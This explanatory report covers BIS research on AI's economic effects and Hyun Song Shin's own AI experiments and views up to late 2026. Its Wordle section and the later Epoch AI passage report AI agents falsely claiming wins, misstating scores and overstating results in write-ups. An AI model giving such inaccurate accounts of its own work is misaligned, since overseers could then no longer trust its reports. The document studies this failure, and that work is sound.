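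*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a later study by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, covers far more of the economy, with data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms may be quicker to buy AI, which would distort a plain comparison, so the economists predicted each European firm's use of AI from how widely similar American firms had adopted it. They found that adopting AI gave firms a one-time 4% increase in output per worker. Even if every firm adopted AI over ten years, this would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, although better models could bring further gains.

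Other BIS economists studied the industry that supplies AI. In work published in March 2025, Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti found that a few companies dominated every stage of the AI supply chain. Large technology companies were expanding across those stages, and the effect on competition was still unclear. These findings supported the chapter's premise that there would be few suppliers, but not its claim that financial firms would therefore act alike. Before Shin left in March 2026, BIS staff also studied the use of AI to monitor markets, AI agents in payments and the financing of AI investment.

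### The forecasts and the evidence from 2026

In 2024 the BIS cited forecasts that AI would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker over the next decade, and mentioned a lower estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Aldasoro and colleagues expected the effect to appear "in the coming years already", because they thought firms could use AI without installing new hardware.

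By late 2026, AI's effect on productivity was still small. Carollo and colleagues concluded that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly had causes that predated generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) reports annual growth of 1.11% in total factor productivity since ChatGPT's debut, slightly below the historical average of 1.23%. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy gets out of its workers and equipment together.

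Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, saw a slightly larger effect. In July he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. The lowest forecast in the BIS chapter was half a point every year. But the forecasts covered a decade, and only two years had passed. Furman also expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, an increase in the middle of the BIS's range. He thought perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI well, while most had barely begun. The 2024 forecasts may therefore still prove right, but the expectation of quick results looks wrong.

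AI has so far had a clearer effect on demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Companies had to build the computers that run AI, so the claim that it needs no new hardware was true only for users, such as an office that subscribes to a chatbot.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but roughly one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American GDP. The construction boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which made households richer and more willing to spend, brought the figure to 0.6%. He called the signs of higher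 productivity "debatable and not large".

These results fit the BIS's second case better than the one it preferred. People expected large gains, spending rose before the gains arrived, and prices rose with it. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and software had risen in price enough to lift overall American inflation. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimated that AI had added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that this effect had grown in recent years.

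However, the American investment writer Larry Swedroe describes a study of 24 EU countries in which producer prices rose more slowly in sectors where more firms used AI. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of firms using AI was associated with inflation 0.3 to 0.6 points lower. The BIS expected this effect from the supply side, but comparing sectors cannot detect a rise in demand that affects all of them. AI may be lowering costs where firms use it while the rush to build it pushes up prices elsewhere.

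The American boom also differs in one respect from the second case in the BIS's model, where households that foresee their gains consume more and investment is slow to pick up. In the United States, companies invested first, on a historic scale, and shareholders' gains then raised consumption. The BIS economists were right to ask whether people would spend before the gains arrived, but they expected the answer to depend on households and paid less attention to investors.

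The St. Louis Fed used its own model to examine what happens if the gains people expect from AI never come. Growth then drops sharply while inflation stays high, and the central bank cannot support growth without worsening inflation, or lower inflation without hurting growth. If the gains come, inflation falls back as the economy's capacity grows.

### Whose work was it?

Shin led the bank's research during most of this work and presented it in public. The BIS biography credits him with developing the bank's work on digital innovation, so he also helped to set its direction. Others did most of the research. When Aldasoro, Doerr, Gambacorta and Rees presented their inflation model in October 2024, their slides ended with a reading list of the 2024 chapter and twelve BIS papers on AI. Gambacorta, who led the bank's unit on innovation and the digital economy, was an author of eight, Aldasoro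 and Doerr of five each, and Shin of two. The presenters may have favoured their own work, but the gap between their counts and Shin's is wide.

One of Shin's two papers was the test with Perez-Cruz. The other, written with Taejin Park and H. Williams, used language models to map economic ideas. These models turn each word or passage into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. In the chapter, the BIS cited this paper for the idea that the same method could reveal a particular economist's or institution's outlook and connect it to interest rate decisions.

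## What has Shin himself found and said about AI, and has it held up?

Shin's own experiments with AI were small, and he ran them with Fernando Perez-Cruz, a BIS colleague. In January 2024 they reported how GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, handled a logic puzzle. A year later they had AI agents play word games and quizzes. Both papers give Shin and Perez-Cruz's views, not the BIS's, although Shin edited the series in which the first appeared. Since becoming governor, he has talked mostly about how global demand for AI affects Korea.

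### A puzzle about a birthday

*Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024) used a puzzle that went viral in 2015. In it, Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday, then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day.

| Month | Possible days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

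Albert says he doesn't know the birthday and is sure Bernard doesn't either. The 18th and 19th each appear only once, so Bernard would know the date if Cheryl had told him either number. Albert can rule that out only if his month is neither May nor June. Bernard replies that he now knows the date, so his day can't be the 14th, which appears in both July and August. Albert then says he knows too, so his month must be July, because August would still leave him two dates. The birthday is 16 July.

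Albert and Bernard talk only about who knows what and never mention a date. The solver has to work out what each of them would have known if Cheryl had said something else. Shin had studied this kind of reasoning in his 1993 paper on common knowledge, which he and Perez-Cruz cite.

GPT-4 solved the original wording in all three runs, and explained the solution differently each time. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and replaced the months with October, January, April and December, which made the answer 16 April. GPT-4 gave 17 December in the first run and another wrong answer in the second, and both times it referred to May and June, which were not in the new puzzle. In the third run it reached 16 April, but its reasoning was faulty. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that GPT-4's mastery of the logic was superficial, and advised central banks to be cautious about using language models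 where they need rigorous economic reasoning.

Six runs of one model are very few. Even if the wording made no difference, two wrong answers in six runs would both fall among the three altered runs one time in five. The stray references to May and June are better evidence than the score. The altered puzzle also renamed Cheryl, Albert and Bernard as Jonnie, John and Jon, which are easy to mix up, so it may have been harder as well as less familiar.

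Perez-Cruz and Shin did not ask GPT-4 to work step by step, which often improves a model's answers. They defended this choice in their *Online annex for “Testing the cognitive limits of large language models”*. They argued that a user who adjusts the prompt is like a teacher finding out how to get the right answer from a pupil, and they wanted to know whether the model could produce a reliable argument without such help. They added that GPT-4 would always give an answer, even after it had gone wrong. Their argument is a fair objection to rewriting a prompt until the right answer appears. It is weaker against a general instruction to reason step by step, which reveals nothing about the solution. Companies soon trained models to reason this way without being asked.

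### Altered puzzles in 2026

Perez-Cruz and Shin expected their result to become outdated quickly, because later models' training text would include the correct analysis. Later models improved on much more than this one puzzle. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) wrote 1,400 puzzles in which each of ten people must work out a fact about themselves from what they see of the others and how the others answer. In the best-known version, children can see who else has a muddy forehead but can't see their own. Some of the puzzles used familiar stories like this one, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final.

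GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model scored between 0.94 and 1 (a perfect score) on the new stories in which everyone could see everyone else. Changing the names and the setting hardly affected their scores, though it had apparently hurt GPT-4's performance.

The models did much worse when each person could see only a random selection of the others. GPT-5 fell to 0.56 on the new stories and 0.34 on the familiar ones. A short formula solves the standard version, but in the harder one the solver must keep track of what each person could have seen. Gabay and colleagues concluded that the models mostly recognise a type of puzzle and apply the solution that goes with it. This is close to what Perez-Cruz and Shin suspected of GPT-4, except that the models now recognise the structure of a puzzle instead of its wording. GPT-5 did better with new stories than familiar ones,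 the reverse of GPT-4's pattern.

The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored no better than chance even on the ordinary muddy-children puzzle. The researchers told them to answer first and explain afterwards, and graded only the first line. A model can cope with that format if it works through the problem before it starts its reply, but otherwise it more or less has to guess. So the old objection about step-by-step reasoning probably applies here too.

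These results may already be out of date, since GPT-5 was more than a year old by the autumn of 2026. In April, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models each attempted 200 puzzles of three difficult kinds and solved none. By October, newer models almost always solved one of those kinds, a relative of sudoku, in under a minute. (The October puzzles came from a newer version of the generator, so the comparison is not exact.)

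Perez-Cruz and Shin had also asked whether such failures came from the size of the models or from a deeper limit on what anyone can learn through language alone, but they did not choose between the two views. Now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, it is hard to defend the idea of a built-in limit on rigorous reasoning. The warning to central banks was sound for GPT-4, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about the models of 2026.

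### Sixty-three games of Wordle

For their second test, described in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) used a whole task, the word game Wordle, instead of a single question. A player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, a yellow tile a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile a letter that is not in it. The main agent tested was a version of Anthropic's Claude that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. It played the daily puzzle 63 times between November 2024 and January 2025.

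Claude did well at things ordinary software often fails at, such as dealing with the privacy notice, closing the instructions and retrying when a click didn't work. But it solved only 17 puzzles, and it falsely reported a win in 42 games. In 16 of those, it had typed an invalid word and never deleted it, so the game ignored every later guess.

| System | Solved | False report of a win | Other failures |
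|---|---|---|---|
| Claude operating a computer | 17 | 42 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given screenshots | 34 | 16 | 13 |
| OpenAI's o1, given screenshots | 50 | 5 | 8 |

The two chatbots had an easier job than the agent because they received fuller instructions and a clean picture of the board. In the authors' judgement, o1 played about as well as a skilled person. When too many words still fitted, it would guess a word that could not be right in order to test more letters. Its weakness was reading the board. It misread the colour of fewer than 2% of letters, yet failed in 13 games, about 20%.

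Such small errors add up quickly. Four guesses contain 20 letters. If the chance of misreading each letter is 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading all 20 correctly is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so errors spoil about 18% of games. At 2% per letter, they would spoil about a third.

In seven of its 13 failures, o1 reported that the feedback was inconsistent but did not recheck the screenshot it had taken the feedback from, as a person could have done. Claude had similar trouble in a history game about placing events on a timeline, where it once reported 20 points and no mistakes after scoring 16.

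Perez-Cruz and Shin argued that the hardest part of a job may not be what holds AI agents back. A central bank needs people who notice that their usual evidence no longer fits, as when inflation rose rapidly in 2021, and who then change course. In the paper's published summary, they expected agents to work in the near term as "co-pilots" that help people rather than replace them.

Another group soon found the same weakness in a different system. Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025), in *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, ran OpenAI's computer-using agent about 200 times on puzzles from eight days, and it won 5.36% of the games. Its accuracy in reading the colours dropped from 42% on the first guess to 6% on the fifth, although it could identify colours on a simple grid. They suspected that the errors came from the way the system divides a screenshot into blocks, because many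 occurred in the middle of the board, where a boundary between blocks probably ran.

If they are right, much of what Perez-Cruz and Shin called a lack of "self-awareness" was poor visual perception. That would not explain why the systems so rarely checked their own work.

### Do agents now know when they are wrong?

Nobody seems to have published the same Wordle test on 2026 models, so the comparison has to use other tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on one series of agent tests in October 2024 and that, less than two years later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97%.

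In early 2025, when the best models scored in single digits on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Perez-Cruz and Shin predicted that AI would pass such tests "much sooner than most people anticipate". In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). Perez-Cruz and Shin also wrote that passing these tests would leave AI "no closer" to general human-level intelligence. That now looks too strong, because after its progress on set problems, AI has also produced results on unsolved ones.

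Language models are still surprisingly weak at simple games. In tests described in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), most of the models in one group made four to twelve mistakes per 100 moves in a game with few possible positions. Leading models also failed to win a single game of Connect Four against an imperfect search program. They lost after about ten moves of their own, whereas perfect play would have lasted at least twenty.

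The concern that models fail to detect gaps in their own knowledge has held up better than the doubts about their reasoning, though it no longer applies equally to all models. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, but in the firm's October tests the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%. Guessing therefore seems to depend on how a company builds and trains its model.

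Longer tasks give a closer parallel to the false Wordle wins. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. A person still has to check what an agent reports on open-ended work like this, much as Perez-Cruz and Shin expected. But their forecast gave no date beyond "the near term", so it was never likely to be proved clearly wrong.

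A colleague of Shin's at his new employer, the Bank of Korea, has taken a similar position. According to Yoon (2026), in *기술로 중앙은행 역량 키우되 주요 의사결정은 인간의 몫*, the bank's head of digital innovation told a conference in September that the main decisions should stay with people.

### The AI boom seen from Seoul

In his *Inaugural address* (2026) as governor, Shin said he expected AI to have "a significant impact" on growth, productivity and labour markets, but none of his four priorities was about AI. He was more worried about the conflict in the Middle East, which was raising oil prices and so pushing inflation up and growth down.

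By June the threat to growth had mostly gone, thanks largely to AI. In *Speech - 76th Anniversary of the Bank of Korea* (2026), Shin told his staff that the worldwide expansion of AI was driving strong exports of Korean semiconductors. The economy had grown by 1.8% in the first quarter. Chip prices had also risen, so the same quantity of exports paid for more imports, and measures of Korea's real purchasing power were growing at nearly double-digit rates. He expected higher incomes, investment and tax revenues to spread some of these gains to the domestic economy.

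Consumer prices were rising by about 3% a year in May, which Shin blamed mainly on oil rather than AI, with some personal services adding to it. He expected stronger demand to push prices up further. He was also concerned about house prices and rents around Seoul, a surge in borrowing to buy shares, and an exchange rate of around 1,500 won to the dollar. With growth strong, he saw no serious conflict between the bank's aims and called for a rate rise "before it is too late". The board raised the rate in July, August and November. The chip boom influenced those decisions chiefly by removing weak growth as a reason to wait.

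Korea's experience also differs from the case the BIS considered more likely in 2024, in which AI first holds prices down. AI first affected Korea's economy by raising foreign demand for Korean chips. The BIS economists had modelled the American economy as a user of AI, but a country that sells the equipment can boom before anyone knows whether the technology will deliver the expected benefits.

The gains have been very uneven. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 13 October, Shin described Korea as a clear example of a "K-shaped economy", in which some parts rise while others lag. Large companies, especially in information technology, had benefited from the AI boom, while results for the rest varied widely by region and industry, according to Caixin's *AI热+通胀高 韩国央行行长申铉松谈如何应对K型经济* (2026). A single interest rate can't suit both groups. In June, Shin had said the government should help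 struggling borrowers through its budget while the central bank dealt with inflation.

Ten days later, at a parliamentary audit, he agreed that AI investment was changing the path of Korea's growth. According to Newsway's *신현송 한은 총재 "韓 잠재성장률 중요 변곡점"* (2026), he promised that by the end of the year there would be a new estimate of potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can keep up without overheating. A boom in chip prices can raise incomes for a time without investment or higher productivity, but he told lawmakers that lasting growth would need both.

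### Factories, regions and productivity

Shin gave his fullest account of AI and productivity on 15 September, when he opened a Bank of Korea symposium on regional economies. Herald Business's *신현송 총재 “지역경제 재설계에 AI 생산성 달려”* (2026) reports that he compared AI to the dynamo, the early electric generator. Factories that switched from steam to electricity in the late nineteenth century gained little at first because their owners had arranged the machines around a steam engine. The large gains came after they redesigned the buildings. Shin took this argument from the economic historian Paul David and concluded that AI also needs "complementary innovation". Workers have to learn new skills, firms have to change how they work, and regions have to connect data centres to local industry.

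This was more cautious than the 2024 policy brief by his BIS colleagues, who expected quick results. The small productivity gains measured so far fit Shin's view better, but they would also fit a technology that never produces large gains. The dynamo comparison gives no way to tell the two apart while the reorganisation is still going on.

The regional estimates at the symposium came from Jung Min-su, a team leader at the bank, who found that jobs in and around Seoul were the most exposed to AI that writes or carries out office tasks. Jobs in provinces with more factories and farms were more exposed to "physical AI", such as robots. He thought AI could widen the gap between the capital and the rest of the country, or narrow it if AI made up for a shortage of skilled workers in provincial services.

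### Would a variety of AI models make markets safer?

On 17 October, at a banking seminar in Bangkok, Shin connected AI to his older work on leverage. He argued that in a market built on borrowed money, firms will all sell at the same time even if they use different AI models. Edaily's *AI 100개가 달라붙어도 매도 버튼은 동시에 누른다…신현송 총재의 경고* (2026) reports that he did not regard technical flaws in AI as the real threat to financial stability.

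The reasoning follows from his account of how banks manage their balance sheets. Suppose two funds each own assets of 100 and have capital of 10, and neither may let its leverage exceed 10. One fund's model forecasts a recovery and the other's forecasts a slump. If prices fall by 1%, each fund has assets of 99, capital of 9 and leverage of 11. Each must then sell assets of 9 to bring its leverage back to 10, whatever its model predicts.

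In its 2024 chapter, the BIS had worried mainly that a few suppliers would provide everyone with similar models. If Shin is right, more competition among suppliers would not remove the danger. At the same seminar he argued that traditional limits on capital and leverage would matter more in the age of AI, according to Newsway's *신현송 한은 총재 "결제는 중앙은행 화폐로"* (2026). His argument is persuasive for funds that are close to their limits and hold the same assets. A variety of models could still help earlier on, by leading funds to buy different assets. He offered this as an argument, not a research result, and no AI-driven crash has yet tested it.

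A search of Shin's papers, speeches and press coverage up to early December 2026 found no statement by him about AI systems escaping human control. The closest passage is in the 2025 paper, where he and Perez-Cruz wrote that agents must stop falsely reporting success before anyone trusts them to work alone.
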